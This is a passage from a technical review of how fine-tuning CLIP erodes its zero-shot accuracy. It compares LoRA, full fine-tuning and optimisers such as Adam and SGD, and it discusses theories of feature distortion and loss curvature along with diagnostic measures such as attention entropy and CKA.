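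The remaining studies each measured retention on one backbone, and their results overlap so much that the backbone cannot be the main cause of the differences. Results on ViT-L/14 span nearly the whole range. Zhai and colleagues' model, fine-tuned on digits, ended at chance, while Tran and colleagues' model, trained on captions with most of its weights frozen, kept 95% of its zero-shot accuracy. On ViT-B/32, full fine-tuning retained 71% in Ding and colleagues' work and 7% on CIFAR-100 in Xia's traffic-sign runs. On ViT-B/16, it retained 64% in Zheng and colleagues' sequence and 79% in Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues' ImageNet runs.

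One result on ViT-B/16 contradicts the rest. *The Geometry of Robustness* reports that ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet raised average accuracy on eight outside datasets from 64.9% to 71.5%, and contrastive fine-tuning raised it to 69.9%. Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues also fine-tuned on ImageNet with the same contrastive loss, apparently on the same backbone, and saw accuracy fall by 14 points. On aircraft, accuracy rose from 19.0% to 24.3% in the first paper and fell from 24.3% to 8.5% in the second.

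The pretrained scores in *The Geometry of Robustness* may explain a little of the rise it reports. Its baseline for cars is 59.7%, close to the 58.9% that Niss and colleagues measured on ViT-B/32 and well below the 65.3% that Wang and colleagues list for ViT-B/16. If the baseline row came from ViT-B/32 and the other rows from ViT-B/16, the gains are overstated. Some gain would remain, though, because the fine-tuned model's 68.5% on EuroSAT is far above the 47.5% that Wang and colleagues list for pretrained ViT-B/16. Until someone reproduces the rise, the losses that the other studies found are the safer guide.

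Changing the backbone can also change several properties that could each affect forgetting. ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 have the same width and depth, and OpenAI trained both on the same data, so comparing them isolates the effect of patch size (49 patches per image against 196). ViT-L/14 has only slightly smaller patches than ViT-B/16, but its image encoder is twice as deep and also wider, so any difference between the two would be mostly an effect of model size. SigLIP differs from CLIP in both its loss and its training data, so a difference in forgetting between them would have at least two possible causes. Pretraining data is the easiest of these properties to isolate, because OpenCLIP, the open-source project from which Niss and colleagues took their model, distributes the same architectures trained on different image collections. None of the studies here uses one recipe to fine-tune two checkpoints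 of the same architecture with different pretraining data and compares their retention.

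## Experiments that vary the optimiser and the size of the update

How far a model's weights move in training depends on the learning rate, the optimiser, the number of weights that train and, for LoRA, the starting values of the correction. With the Adam optimiser and Xia's settings, the first training step moves the image encoder's weights about 12 times less under LoRA than under full fine-tuning at the same learning rate, or about 20 times less if the visual projection stays frozen. LoRA might therefore keep more zero-shot accuracy because it takes smaller steps, and full fine-tuning could take smaller steps too. Experiments with different optimisers and step sizes test part of this idea on CLIP, but they measure accuracy only on the target dataset. The studies that track both learning and forgetting over a range of learning rates use language models.

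### How far the first step moves the weights

The gradient of a weight is the rate at which the loss changes when that weight changes. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each weight by its gradient times the learning rate, so a weight with a small gradient barely moves. Adam and its variant AdamW, which Xia used, rescale the gradient first. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient, and it changes the weight by

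−η m / (√v + ε)

where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. On the first step, after Adam corrects for having no history, m is the gradient and √v is the gradient's absolute size. Their ratio is 1 or −1, so practically every weight moves by η, however small its gradient.

The length of a step is the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes. If N weights each move by η, the length is η√N. The image encoder of ViT-B/32 has about 88 million weights, so the first step of full fine-tuning has a length of about 9,400η.

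The length of LoRA's first step can be estimated from the matrix sizes and Adam's update rule. The figures below are estimates made this way, not measurements from any of the studies. They assume a 768 by 768 matrix, rank 8 and α = 16, which makes the correction 2BA.

1. B starts at zero. The gradient of A contains B as a factor, so it is also zero, and A does not move on the first step.
2. Every entry of B moves by η.
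3. PEFT, Hugging Face's library for LoRA and similar methods, by default draws the entries of A uniformly between −1/√768 and 1/√768. A typical entry has a size of about 0.021.
4. Each weight of the large matrix changes by 2η times a sum of eight entries of A with mixed signs. Such a sum is typically about √8 × 0.021 = 0.059, so the weight moves by about 0.118η.

Full fine-tuning would move the same weight by η, which is 8.5 times as far. Xia's LoRA also adapts only 24 matrices, which hold 14 million weights, about a sixth of the encoder. Its first step over those matrices is about 440η long, 1/21 as long as in full fine-tuning.

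| What trains (ViT-B/32 image encoder, rank 8, α = 16) | Length of the first step | Compared with full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 9,400η | – |
| LoRA on query and value matrices | 440η | 21 times shorter |
| The same, plus the visual projection | 770η | 12 times shorter |
| LoRA on all linear layers | 940η | 10 times shorter |

Xia's LoRA runs match the row with the visual projection. On the first step, each weight in that projection moves by η, and together these weights move further than all the LoRA corrections. The factor of 10 for all linear layers equals the ratio between the best learning rates that Thinking Machines found in language models. This agreement may be chance, because the estimate changes with α and the rank.

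For other settings, the first step changes each weight by αη/√(3kr), where k is the number of columns in the matrix and r is the rank. Doubling α doubles this step, and raising the rank at fixed α shrinks it. If the code does not divide the correction by the rank, as in Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues' formula, the first step instead grows with √r. Their rank-256 runs would then have started with steps eight times as large as their rank-4 runs. Even at rank 256, each weight would have moved only a third as far as under full fine-tuning, so the size of the first step cannot explain why rank 256 did more damage.

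Later steps matter too, because A starts to change once B is no longer zero. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, the 300 steps in Xia's November runs on EuroSAT could change any entry of A or B by up to about 0.03, which is more than the typical starting size of A's entries. The product BA can then grow faster than linearly with the number of steps.

The estimate also allows a rough check of Xia's November comparison. On EuroSAT and DTD, the chosen rates were 10⁻⁴ for LoRA and 10⁻⁵ for full fine-tuning. The first steps were therefore nearly equal in length, at about 0.077 for LoRA and 0.094 for full fine-tuning, yet LoRA retained at least twice as much CIFAR-100 accuracy after training on either dataset. A shorter first step therefore does not account for LoRA's lead on these two datasets. On Pets and GTSRB, full fine-tuning used 3 × 10⁻⁵, and its first step was almost four times as long as LoRA's.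 The check covers only the first step, and the total distance over a run depends on how consistently successive steps point the same way.

### SGD against Adam with a few images per class

The few-shot study by Mrabah and colleagues compares optimisers for full fine-tuning. Each optimiser was used to train both encoders for 30 epochs at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, in batches of up to 64 images. SGD did not fail, although it trained the same weights as the optimisers that did. This is evidence against the explanation researchers had often given, that full fine-tuning fails because training so many weights makes it easy to overfit a handful of images.

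| Backbone and images per class | Pretrained CLIP | Full fine-tuning, Adam | LoRA, Adam | Full fine-tuning, SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, 2 images | 60.2% | 9.4% | 68.3% | 70.6% |
| ViT-B/16, 2 images | 64.1% | 11.0% | 73.3% | 75.5% |
| ViT-B/16, 16 images | 64.1% | 31.1% | 82.0% | 83.0% |

Target accuracy is averaged over the 11 datasets. Full fine-tuning with Adam ended far below CLIP's accuracy before training, and changing the weight decay in AdamW made almost no difference. Shampoo and SOAP, which use more elaborate gradient statistics, also did much worse than SGD. Adding momentum, which averages successive gradients, gave results close to those of plain SGD.

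SGD leads LoRA by only one to two points in these rows, and nobody tuned the settings for either method. Mrabah and colleagues ran LoRA at rank 2 with a single learning rate of 10⁻⁴, half the rate that Zanella and Ben Ayed used for their version. A better rate could close a gap of that size. The collapse under Adam is far too large to explain this way. Full fine-tuning with SGD avoids that collapse, so training all the weights does not have to fail when images are scarce.

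Differences in step size explain much of the table. In runs with one image per class, Adam's first step was 82 times as long as SGD's on EuroSAT, 126 times on DTD and 213 times on Pets, because SGD scales each change by the gradient and most gradients are small. By the estimate used above, Adam's first step under full fine-tuning was 36 to 73 times as long as LoRA's in these experiments, depending on whether the code divides α by the rank. LoRA used the same optimiser and learning rate as full fine-tuning with Adam, but its steps were much closer in size to SGD's.

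### The case against Adam's second moment

Mrabah and colleagues trace the collapse to the running average v, known as the second moment. In Adam, v should reflect how large each weight's squared gradient usually is on the task. With one image per class, Adam has to estimate this from 10 satellite tiles or 37 photographs of pets. They found that, at the pretrained weights, v was smaller when computed from these few images than from the full training set, in all six combinations of three datasets and two encoders. Adam divides by √v, so a value that is too small makes the step too long. An Adam-style step computed entirely from the few images was about three times as long as one computed from the full training set.

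The mismatch then grows during training. As the model fits its few images, their gradients shrink, and v, Adam's running average of squared gradients, shrinks by a larger factor. On the text encoder in the EuroSAT runs, v fell 71 times as much as the gradient did, with both measured relative to the full training set. Part of that gap comes from squaring, since a tenfold drop in a gradient is a hundredfold drop in its square. Adam divides by the square root of v, which undoes much of the difference.

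Mrabah and colleagues provide stronger evidence from an intervention. They lowered Adam's learning rate once, before training, so that its first step was as long as SGD's, and left the rest of Adam unchanged. On six datasets with 1 to 16 images per class, this raised mean accuracy from 14.51% to 76.03%, slightly above SGD's 74.93%. The same correction on SigLIP raised the mean from 38.88% to 76.60%, against 76.28% for SGD. Matching the step length at every step did slightly worse than matching it only at the first.

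The intervention establishes that Adam's steps were too long, but it is much weaker evidence that scarce data caused this. Adam's first step moves every weight by η whether v comes from ten images or ten thousand, and the measured ratio of Adam's first step to SGD's stayed between 139 and 151 from 1 to 16 images per class.

A later diagnostic in the same paper is also evidence against this explanation. The earlier measurements used batches of up to 256 images, and larger batches change the squared gradient because averaging over more images cancels noise. With batches of 16 for both the few images and the full training set, v was not too small. At one image per class, the median ratio was 1.26, so v was slightly too large. At 16 images per class, the few-shot step was only 3% longer than the full-data step, yet Adam reached only 30.0% accuracy, against 82.2% for SGD.

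A simpler explanation is that 10⁻⁴ is too high a learning rate for Adam when it trains more than 100 million weights. In a sweep over seven rates, Adam's mean accuracy rose from 15.04% at 10⁻⁴ to 76.10% at 10⁻⁶, while SGD at 10⁻⁴ reached 74.61% on the same runs. Raising the rate gradually to 10⁻⁴ over the first 5% of training and then lowering it gave 76.28%, so most of the damage evidently happens in the first few steps.

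The table shows the longer training runs with one image per class, averaged over six datasets. It pairs each Adam learning rate with an SGD rate 100 times as high, so the first steps are roughly similar in length.

| Adam's rate | After 30 epochs | After 300 epochs | SGD's rate | After 30 epochs | After 300 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 4.7% | 4.8% | 10⁻² | 4.2% | 8.5% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 64.7% | 47.3% | 10⁻³ | 61.6% | 56.4% |
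| 10⁻⁶ | 79.7% | 73.3% | 10⁻⁴ | 78.8% | 74.0% |

Zero-shot accuracy also collapses with SGD when the learning rate is high enough, and after 30 epochs SGD and Adam differ by about three points at most. After 300 epochs SGD is ahead at every pair of learning rates, by nine points in the middle row. SGD at 10⁻⁵ was the most stable setting, with 80.1% accuracy after 300 epochs. The 300-epoch experiment does not include the matching Adam run, at 10⁻⁷.

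### Small steps and retention

Mrabah and colleagues tested each model only on the dataset it was trained on, including in the additional experiments on step size. Their results therefore do not show whether SGD, or Adam with smaller steps, preserves zero-shot accuracy on other datasets.

Some of their measurements make good retention plausible, since 30 epochs of SGD on one image per class changed CLIP's weights by only 0.007% to 0.013% of their norm. But a change this small can still be harmful. On DTD, the model began to overfit after 10 epochs. Its loss on the 47 training images kept falling, while its loss on the full training set rose from a minimum of 1.698 to 1.781.

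Niss and colleagues provide the closest evidence on how well CLIP retains accuracy under SGD. Their fully fine-tuned model kept 92% of its average accuracy on other benchmarks after training on GTSRB with SGD. Xia's models, trained with AdamW, had the same architecture and similar target accuracy but kept between 7% and 20%, depending on the benchmark. The gap is large enough to justify a controlled test, but the optimiser may explain only part of it, because the studies also differ in the pretrained checkpoint, the amount of training data and the outside benchmarks.

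Lowering Adam's learning rate to 10⁻⁶ does not reliably prevent the loss either, because a rate that is safe for a few dozen steps can still move the weights far over thousands. With one image per class, 30 epochs on Pets take only 30 steps. In Xia's much longer April runs, full fine-tuning probably lost most of its zero-shot accuracy even at the lowest learning rates.

### Learning and forgetting in language models

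Researchers have varied the learning rate more thoroughly in language models than in CLIP. In language models, forgetting usually means that the model gets worse at predicting general text, or at an earlier task, after training on something new such as mathematics. These results apply to CLIP only by analogy, because a language model usually keeps its training objective, predicting the next word, when it is fine-tuned. The standard recipe for CLIP trains a new classifier instead of using the contrastive objective, which could worsen forgetting in ways that language models would not show.

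The best-known result is from Biderman and colleagues (2024), who concluded that LoRA learns less and forgets less than full fine-tuning. According to *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (Liu, Wang and Zhang, 2026), that comparison used only one learning rate per method, the one that was best for the new task.

Using the same learning rate for both methods can produce an even larger contrast. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning*, Pandey (2026) trained BERT, an older language model, on four text-classification tasks in a row, with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ for both methods. Accuracy on earlier tasks fell by an average of 19.9 points under full fine-tuning and 0.6 points under LoRA. But full fine-tuning still finished with higher average accuracy, at 64.5% compared with 59.5% for LoRA. The forgetting score measures the drop from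 each task's accuracy just after training, so a model that learned little can only show a small drop. A tenfold higher learning rate for LoRA would have been a fairer test.

Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model, from scratch with either AdamW or a newer optimiser, Muon, and then fine-tuned it on mathematics, instruction following or programming. They searched a grid of learning rates for each fine-tuning method and also evaluated checkpoints saved during fine-tuning. For each method they kept only the checkpoints that no other checkpoint of that method beat on both learning and forgetting. For every LoRA checkpoint, some checkpoint from full fine-tuning forgot less and learned the new task at least as well. Higher LoRA ranks generally did better than lower ones but never matched full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning with AdamW also gave the best trade-off on the larger Llama-2-7B.

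Full fine-tuning gave the best trade-off between learning and forgetting when it used the same optimiser as pretraining, whether that was AdamW or Muon. Fine-tuning with SGD gave reasonably good results on the new tasks but caused considerably more forgetting at the same level of learning. Liu and colleagues attribute the advantage of matching the optimiser to a fit between the shape of the updates and the loss curvature left by the pretraining optimiser.

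If this held for CLIP, which OpenAI trained with Adam, AdamW with a suitable learning rate should forget less than SGD at equal target accuracy. Comparing the results of Niss and colleagues with those of Xia suggests the opposite, and the results of Mrabah and colleagues can't settle the question because they don't include retention. SGD could be easier to use at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and still have a worse trade-off between target accuracy and retention after a full sweep.

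Li, Lu and Liu (2026), in *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, compared LoRA with five other parameter-efficient methods, choosing the learning rate for each method separately. They trained language models with 7 and 8 billion weights on mathematics and programming, and ran parallel experiments on an image generator. LoRA limited forgetting most consistently while staying competitive on the new tasks. DoRA usually scored somewhat higher on the new tasks but caused somewhat more forgetting. PiSSA, which starts its corrections from the strongest directions of the pretrained matrices, often caused more forgetting.

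The size of a change did not fully explain forgetting in these experiments. Li and colleagues restored parts of the adapted matrices to their pretrained state and found that restoring the strongest directions reduced forgetting the most, in some cases even when that edit was smaller than the alternatives. This fits the idea behind Comp-LoRA, which keeps its corrections out of CLIP's strongest directions.

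These results are compatible because they compare different things. Suppose, as an invented example, that full fine-tuning at the learning rate best for the new task reaches 95% on that task and keeps 40% of an old ability. At a third of that rate, it reaches 92% and keeps 85%. LoRA at its own best rate reaches 91% and keeps 80%. Comparing only the best rates shows that LoRA learns less and forgets less, as Biderman and colleagues found. Comparing every rate shows that full fine-tuning at the lower rate learns more and forgets less than LoRA, as Liu and colleagues found. Li and colleagues' finding that LoRA can forget less than other adapters is also compatible, because their main comparison is among parameter-efficient methods.

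Xia's November study has the same design as the comparison by Biderman and colleagues, but its EuroSAT runs at lower learning rates suggest that LoRA's lead on CLIP is harder to overturn than in the invented example. It is unclear whether an even lower rate or an earlier checkpoint would close the gap.

### What a full sweep on CLIP would need

To settle the question, a sweep would need to map each method's accuracy-retention frontier, the runs that no other run of that method beats on both target accuracy and retention. Each method would need its own learning rates, chosen to cover a similar range of step sizes. For full fine-tuning with AdamW, seven rates from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁴, each about three times the one before, would include the rates where few-shot accuracy peaked and collapsed. Compared with these, LoRA at rank 8 and α = 16 would need rates about ten times as high, up to 10⁻³, and SGD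 about a hundred times as high, up to 10⁻².

The sweep should also save several checkpoints per run, because stopping early can reduce both learning and forgetting too. Each checkpoint should be scored on the target and on several outside benchmarks. The frontier keeps only the best runs, which gives an advantage to methods with more runs, so each method should have the same number of learning rates, seeds and checkpoints. Runs should be selected for the frontier using validation images and scored on separate test images.

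The rest of the training recipe has to stay fixed. Every method should use the same loss and start its classifier from the text vectors, so that none has to learn a classifier from scratch. LoRA should run both with and without training the visual projection, because the projection supplies most of LoRA's first step when it is trained. Recording how far the weights moved by the end of each run would show whether LoRA still retains more zero-shot accuracy than full fine-tuning after the same total change.

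Three methods, seven rates, four target datasets and three seeds make 252 runs, and the LoRA variant with a frozen projection would add 84. Mrabah and colleagues needed about 20 minutes to fine-tune ViT-B/16 on 16 images from each of 397 scene categories, with little difference between LoRA, SGD and Adam. At that speed, all 336 runs would take under five days on the same hardware, not counting the evaluations.

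Few papers tune the learning rate separately for each method, even where doing so takes little compute. Li and colleagues reviewed 64 papers that compare parameter-efficient methods with earlier ones, and only seven clearly documented choosing each method's learning rate from at least three candidates on validation data.

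## Theory and internal measurements of why zero-shot accuracy falls

Smaller updates usually reduce zero-shot accuracy less, but update size alone does not explain why training on satellite tiles makes CLIP worse at recognising cats. One theory explains the accuracy drop by the directions that the training images cover, and another by the curvature of the loss function. Researchers have tested parts of both with measurements inside fine-tuned models.

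### Gradients change features only along the training data

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, analysed about the simplest network that has both features and a classifier:

f(x) = vᵀBx

Here x is an input with d numbers, B is a k-by-d matrix that turns x into k features, and v holds k classifier weights. B is pretrained and plays the role of CLIP's image encoder. The vector v is new, like the linear classifier in the standard recipe. The model predicts a number instead of a class and trains on squared error.

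If the rows of a matrix X are the training inputs and Y holds the correct outputs, the gradient of the training loss with respect to B is

2v(XBᵀv − Y)ᵀX

The expression ends in X, so every row of the gradient is a weighted sum of training inputs. If a direction u is at right angles to all the training inputs, then Xu is zero, so the gradient multiplied by u is also zero and gradient descent never changes Bu. Features therefore change only along directions present in the training data, and Kumar and colleagues call this uneven change feature distortion.

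An invented example with two-dimensional inputs and a single feature shows how it causes errors. Suppose the true rule is y = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ and pretraining has found the perfect feature, B = (0.6, 0.8), so the model is correct for every input when v = 1. All the training inputs lie along the first axis, for example x = (1, 0) with y = 0.6. A linear probe trains only v, learns v = 1, and is correct on both axes.

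Full fine-tuning from v = 0 raises v and the first entry of B together, while the second entry of B stays at 0.8. With very small steps, training stops at v ≈ 0.67 and B ≈ (0.90, 0.80). The product of v and the first entry of B is then 0.6, so the training loss is zero. But on the input (0, 1) the model outputs 0.53 instead of 0.80, and no training example could correct this error.

The error comes from the classifier's poor starting point. If v starts at 1, the training error is already zero and B never changes. If v starts far from the right value, as a random classifier almost always does, it cannot get there without changing B, because the gradient for each contains the other. With very small steps, vvᵀ − BBᵀ stays constant throughout training, which fixes how much B must change for a given change in v.

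### What the theorem assumes

Kumar and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on the error. At every moment of fine-tuning,

√(error on new data) ≥ √σ · [ (c/√k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w\*‖) / (1 + ‖w\*‖)² − ε ]

φ measures how far the starting classifier is from the ideal one, and ε measures how far the pretrained features are from ideal features. The cosine c is larger when the pretrained features respond more to directions outside the training data. σ is larger when the new data covers all directions well, and w\* is the correct overall rule. The bound grows with φ, which formalizes the point about random classifiers. The bound holds throughout training, so stopping early does not avoid the error.

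The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The network is linear, and the learning rate is vanishingly small.
- One set of features works for both the training data and the new data, and the pretrained features are close to it. If ε is large, the bound falls below zero and says nothing.
- The training inputs cover only some of the possible directions, and the new data includes others.
- For the bound to be large, the classifier has to start far from the ideal one, as a random or zero classifier normally does.

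It also guarantees errors in some directions outside the training data, not in all of them.

Kumar and colleagues tested the idea on real networks under ten distribution shifts. Full fine-tuning was more accurate than linear probing on the target dataset (85.1% against 82.9%) but less accurate on the shifted images (59.3% against 66.2%). Choosing the stopping point and learning rate on the shifted test images, which nobody could do in practice, raised full fine-tuning only to 61.3%, while linear probing reached 67.1%. The result reversed when they broke an assumption of the theory. With weaker pretrained features, full fine-tuning beat linear probing on shifted animal photographs, 71% to 66%. It also did better on CIFAR-10.1, a near copy of the CIFAR-10 training data, 92.3% to 82.7%.

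Their direct measurement of feature movement is less convincing. They fine-tuned on photographs of 17 kinds of animal and tested on other varieties of the same animals. Features of images like those in training moved by an average of 0.0188. Features of the shifted images moved less, as predicted, but only by 11%, to an average of 0.0167. In the linear model, features of inputs at right angles to the training data would not move at all, so most of the feature movement in real images from a new source is shared with the training images. Training the classifier before the encoder reduced both movements by a factor of nearly 20.

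### Fixed text vectors and moving image vectors

All these tests use the trained classifier to label new images. Zero-shot evaluation on an outside benchmark uses CLIP's unchanged text vectors instead, and this reverses which images are at risk. If a text vector t replaces v in the linear model, the zero-shot score is tᵀBx. Fine-tuning does not change Bx when x is orthogonal to every training input, so the score and the zero-shot accuracy on such images would stay the same.

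Under a distribution shift, accuracy can fall because fine-tuning has changed the classifier but left some features as they were. On a benchmark outside the fine-tuning task, the risk is that the features have changed and no longer match the fixed text vectors. When training on satellite tiles destroys accuracy on CIFAR-100, the two kinds of image must share directions inside the encoder. This is plausible because the same weights process every photograph, and all photographs contain edges, colours and textures.

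Adam rescales each entry of the gradient separately, so its update is no longer a weighted sum of training inputs and can change features in directions absent from the training data. Most of the CLIP studies use Adam or AdamW, so the claim of unchanged features holds only approximately for them.

A two-dimensional example shows how moving the image vectors can change a prediction. Suppose the text vector for "cat" points at 0°, the one for "dog" at 50°, and the image vector of a cat photograph at 20°. The photograph's similarity is cos 20° = 0.94 to "cat" and cos 30° = 0.87 to "dog", so the model classifies it as a cat. Fine-tuning then rotates every image vector 10° toward "dog". The photograph now points at 30°, its similarity is 0.87 to "cat" and 0.94 to "dog", and the model classifies it as a dog.

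The rotation has broken the match between images and text without changing the angles between the image vectors. A linear probe trained on the new vectors would separate cats from dogs as well as before, and applying the same 10° rotation to the text vectors would restore every score.

The standard recipe does not penalize such a turn, because the new classifier can turn with the image vectors, and a random start probably encourages it. Cross-entropy pushes an image vector towards the classifier's column for the correct class and away from the other columns, and random columns point in directions unrelated to the meaning of the class names. If the columns start as text vectors, the first updates at least push each image vector towards the description of its class.

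If the scores are a more realistic 0.27 and 0.24, and the two text vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.8, rotating the image vector by 2.7° in the least favourable direction makes the scores equal.

*Lipsum-FT* similarly argues, in words, that contrastive pretraining connects the image encoder closely to the text encoder, and that fine-tuning distorts the image representations and weakens this connection. The paper hypothesises that earlier remedies work because they indirectly preserve the connection. *Lipsum-FT* uses "feature distortion" to mean the amount by which features change, while *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias* defines it as a failure to update features in directions orthogonal to the training data. The same model can therefore be criticised for changing its features too much under one definition and too little under the other.

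### The second-order estimate of forgetting

The other theory ignores the data and looks at the shape of the loss around the pretrained weights. Let L be the loss on whatever the model should not forget, θ₀ the pretrained weights and Δ the change that fine-tuning makes. For a small change,

L(θ₀ + Δ) ≈ L(θ₀) + gᵀΔ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ

where g is the gradient of L at θ₀ and H is the matrix of its second derivatives, which describes the curvature. If pretraining has reached a minimum of L, the gradient is zero there, and the increase in loss is

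forgetting ≈ ½ ΔᵀHΔ

or half of change times curvature times change. *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (2020) used this expression for models that learn tasks in sequence, and bounded forgetting by half the largest curvature times the squared length of the change.

Suppose the curvature of the loss is 100 along one direction and 1 along another. A change of length 0.1 along the first direction raises the loss by ½ × 100 × 0.01 = 0.5. A change twice as long along the second raises it by ½ × 1 × 0.04 = 0.02, 25 times less. A larger update can therefore cause much less forgetting than a smaller one.

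*PLATE* (2026) gives a bound on forgetting that separates the size of a weight change from its direction. If a method can change the weights only within some set of directions, a change of length ρ causes forgetting of at most about ½λρ², where λ is the largest curvature of the loss within that set. Full fine-tuning allows every direction, so its λ is the largest curvature overall. This is an upper limit, and a given run of full fine-tuning may happen to move along flat directions. According to *PLATE*, λ is also generally intractable to compute and hard to approximate without the old data. *Sculpting Subspaces* (2025), a paper on language models, avoids computing λ by using the strongest directions of each weight matrix as a stand-in for the steepest directions of the loss.

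To see what rank does, it helps to write the estimate for a single weight matrix. Liu and colleagues do this in their study of optimisers for language models. They treat each layer separately, approximate the curvature by the average squared gradient, and keep only the part that depends on the layer's inputs. Forgetting in that layer is then roughly

½ × average of ‖ΔW x‖²

where ΔW is the change in the matrix and x runs over the inputs that the layer receives from the pretraining data. In other words, a change does harm to the extent that it alters the layer's outputs on old data.

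A rank-one change to a matrix with 768 columns acts on a single input direction, so the harm it does depends on how strongly the old data uses that direction. A full-rank change of the same total length ρ, spread evenly over all 768 directions, does an average amount of harm. If one direction carried a tenth of the total squared size of the inputs, a rank-one change along it would do 77 times as much harm as the evenly spread change. Along a direction that the old data hardly uses, it would do almost none. Averaged over random directions, a rank-one change does the same amount of harm as the full-rank change.

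### What the estimate says about LoRA

By this estimate, LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning if it changes the weights less or changes them along flatter directions. A low rank does not guarantee either. The estimate is therefore consistent with the results of Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues, in which LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning at low ranks but more at ranks 128 and 256. It also fits Li and colleagues' finding that restoring the strongest directions of adapted matrices reduced forgetting the most, since those directions tend to affect the outputs most.

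Liu and colleagues also give a theoretical argument against LoRA. Pretraining leaves a pattern in the layer inputs that depends on the optimiser; Adam, for example, makes them sparse. The weight update that forgets least has a structure that matches this pattern, and LoRA's update, a product of two thin matrices, generally cannot have that structure. This would explain why full fine-tuning gave a better trade-off between learning and forgetting in their language-model experiments, but the proof relies on strong simplifying assumptions, and they did not test it on CLIP.

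Kumar and colleagues' argument about gradients also does not carry over to LoRA. Only B changes on the first step, so the correction BA at first acts on inputs along the rows of A, which at rank 8 are eight random directions. It can therefore immediately alter the features of images orthogonal to the training data. If LoRA does less harm to images outside the training data, it is not because it leaves those directions unchanged.

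Applying the second-order estimate to CLIP raises two problems. First, it uses the curvature of the pretraining loss, a contrastive loss on 400 million web images, rather than that of the error on CIFAR-100. CLIP is not at a minimum for any particular benchmark, so the gradient term may not be zero, and a small change can lower the error on some datasets. This may explain the gains on scenes and satellite tiles when Tran and colleagues trained on captions. Second, the estimate holds only for small changes, so it is at most a rough guide for a model whose accuracy has fallen to chance.

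### Lost features or lost alignment

The rotation in the example destroys zero-shot accuracy but leaves the features as useful as before. Comparing the zero-shot and linear-probe scores that Mukhoti and colleagues measured on the same fine-tuned ViT-B/32 encoders shows how far this happens in practice. The runs below initialize the classifier with the text vectors and train the whole image encoder with cross-entropy and AdamW at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. The figures are changes in percentage points, and the averages cover the eight datasets other than the target.

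| Fine-tuned on | Average change, zero-shot | Average change, linear probe | CIFAR-100, zero-shot | CIFAR-100, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | −4.8 | −1.6 | −8.6 | −3.6 |
| DTD (textures) | −11.4 | −3.0 | −21.0 | −8.2 |
| EuroSAT (satellite tiles) | −14.9 | −5.7 | −24.6 | −9.8 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | −23.9 | −5.9 | −42.6 | −19.8 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | −23.4 | −11.1 | −46.2 | −24.1 |
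| MNIST (handwritten digits) | −28.8 | −8.8 | −50.7 | −21.1 |

Zero-shot accuracy always fell further than linear-probe accuracy, usually two to four times as far, so much of the loss comes from weaker alignment between the image features and the text. But probe accuracy fell too, and on CIFAR-100 it fell about half as much as zero-shot accuracy. The features had lost some of the information that distinguishes the dataset's 100 categories, or at least no longer held it in a form that a linear classifier could use.

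The clearest case of lost alignment is RESISC45, a second satellite dataset with 45 kinds of scene. After fine-tuning on EuroSAT, zero-shot accuracy on RESISC45 fell by 28.4 points, more than on any other dataset. Probe accuracy fell by 2.2 points, to 89.7%, so the encoder's features still separated the scenes almost as well as before. This pattern would be expected if features move most along directions shared with the training data. Satellite scenes resemble the training images, so their vectors moved a long way from the text vectors.

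Fine-tuning CLIP on MNIST lowered its zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 58.0 points, but a probe on the fine-tuned encoder still reached 79.3%, down from 94.9%. The encoder may therefore retain most of the information needed for other tasks even when its zero-shot accuracy falls sharply.

The averages hide some gains. After training on traffic signs, the probe score on house numbers rose by 16.8 points, presumably because speed-limit signs also contain digits. Without the house-number dataset, the average probe loss in the GTSRB row would be 9.1 points instead of 5.9. The probe is also a lenient test, because it trains on thousands of labelled images and can use features that are much less clearly separated than before. Probe and zero-shot accuracy start from different baselines, so the ratio between the columns is only a rough measure of how the loss divides.

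Using text during training does not protect the features. With FLYP, which trains both encoders on the contrastive loss, average probe accuracy fell more than with cross-entropy for seven of the ten target datasets, including EuroSAT (−6.7 points) and GTSRB (−8.5). The problem also occurs in models without a text encoder. Mukhoti and colleagues fine-tuned several models on ImageNet and probed them on five other datasets. Average accuracy fell by 2.9 points for CLIP's ViT-B/16, and by 2.7 for DINOv2 and 5.1 for MAE, which are both image-only models. Larger CLIP models had smaller drops, with 3.0 points for ViT-B/32 and 2.3 for ViT-L/14.

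### Attention entropy and CKA

A linear probe needs labels for the classes in question. In the November study, Xia asked whether signals measured on a few hundred unlabelled target images could predict how much zero-shot accuracy a run would lose. Each signal compares the adapted encoder with the pretrained one.

Attention entropy describes how widely the encoder looks at the image. Besides the 49 patches, ViT-B/32 processes an extra position called the CLS token, which gathers information from the patches and supplies the final image vector. In each block, the CLS token gives each patch j a share a_j of its attention, and the shares add up to one. The entropy is

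H = −Σ_j a_j log a_j

Attention entropy is zero if all the attention falls on one patch and log 49 ≈ 3.9 if it is spread evenly over all 49. Xia averaged this entropy over images, attention heads and blocks, and reported the percentage change from pretrained CLIP.

CKA (centred kernel alignment) compares two sets of features. For one block, let each row of P be the pretrained CLS features of one image and each row of Q the adapted features of the same image, with the average of each column subtracted. Then

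CKA = ‖PᵀQ‖² / (‖PᵀP‖ ‖QᵀQ‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The result is 1 if the images have the same pattern of similarities to one another in both models, and it falls towards 0 as that pattern changes. Xia averaged it over the 12 blocks.

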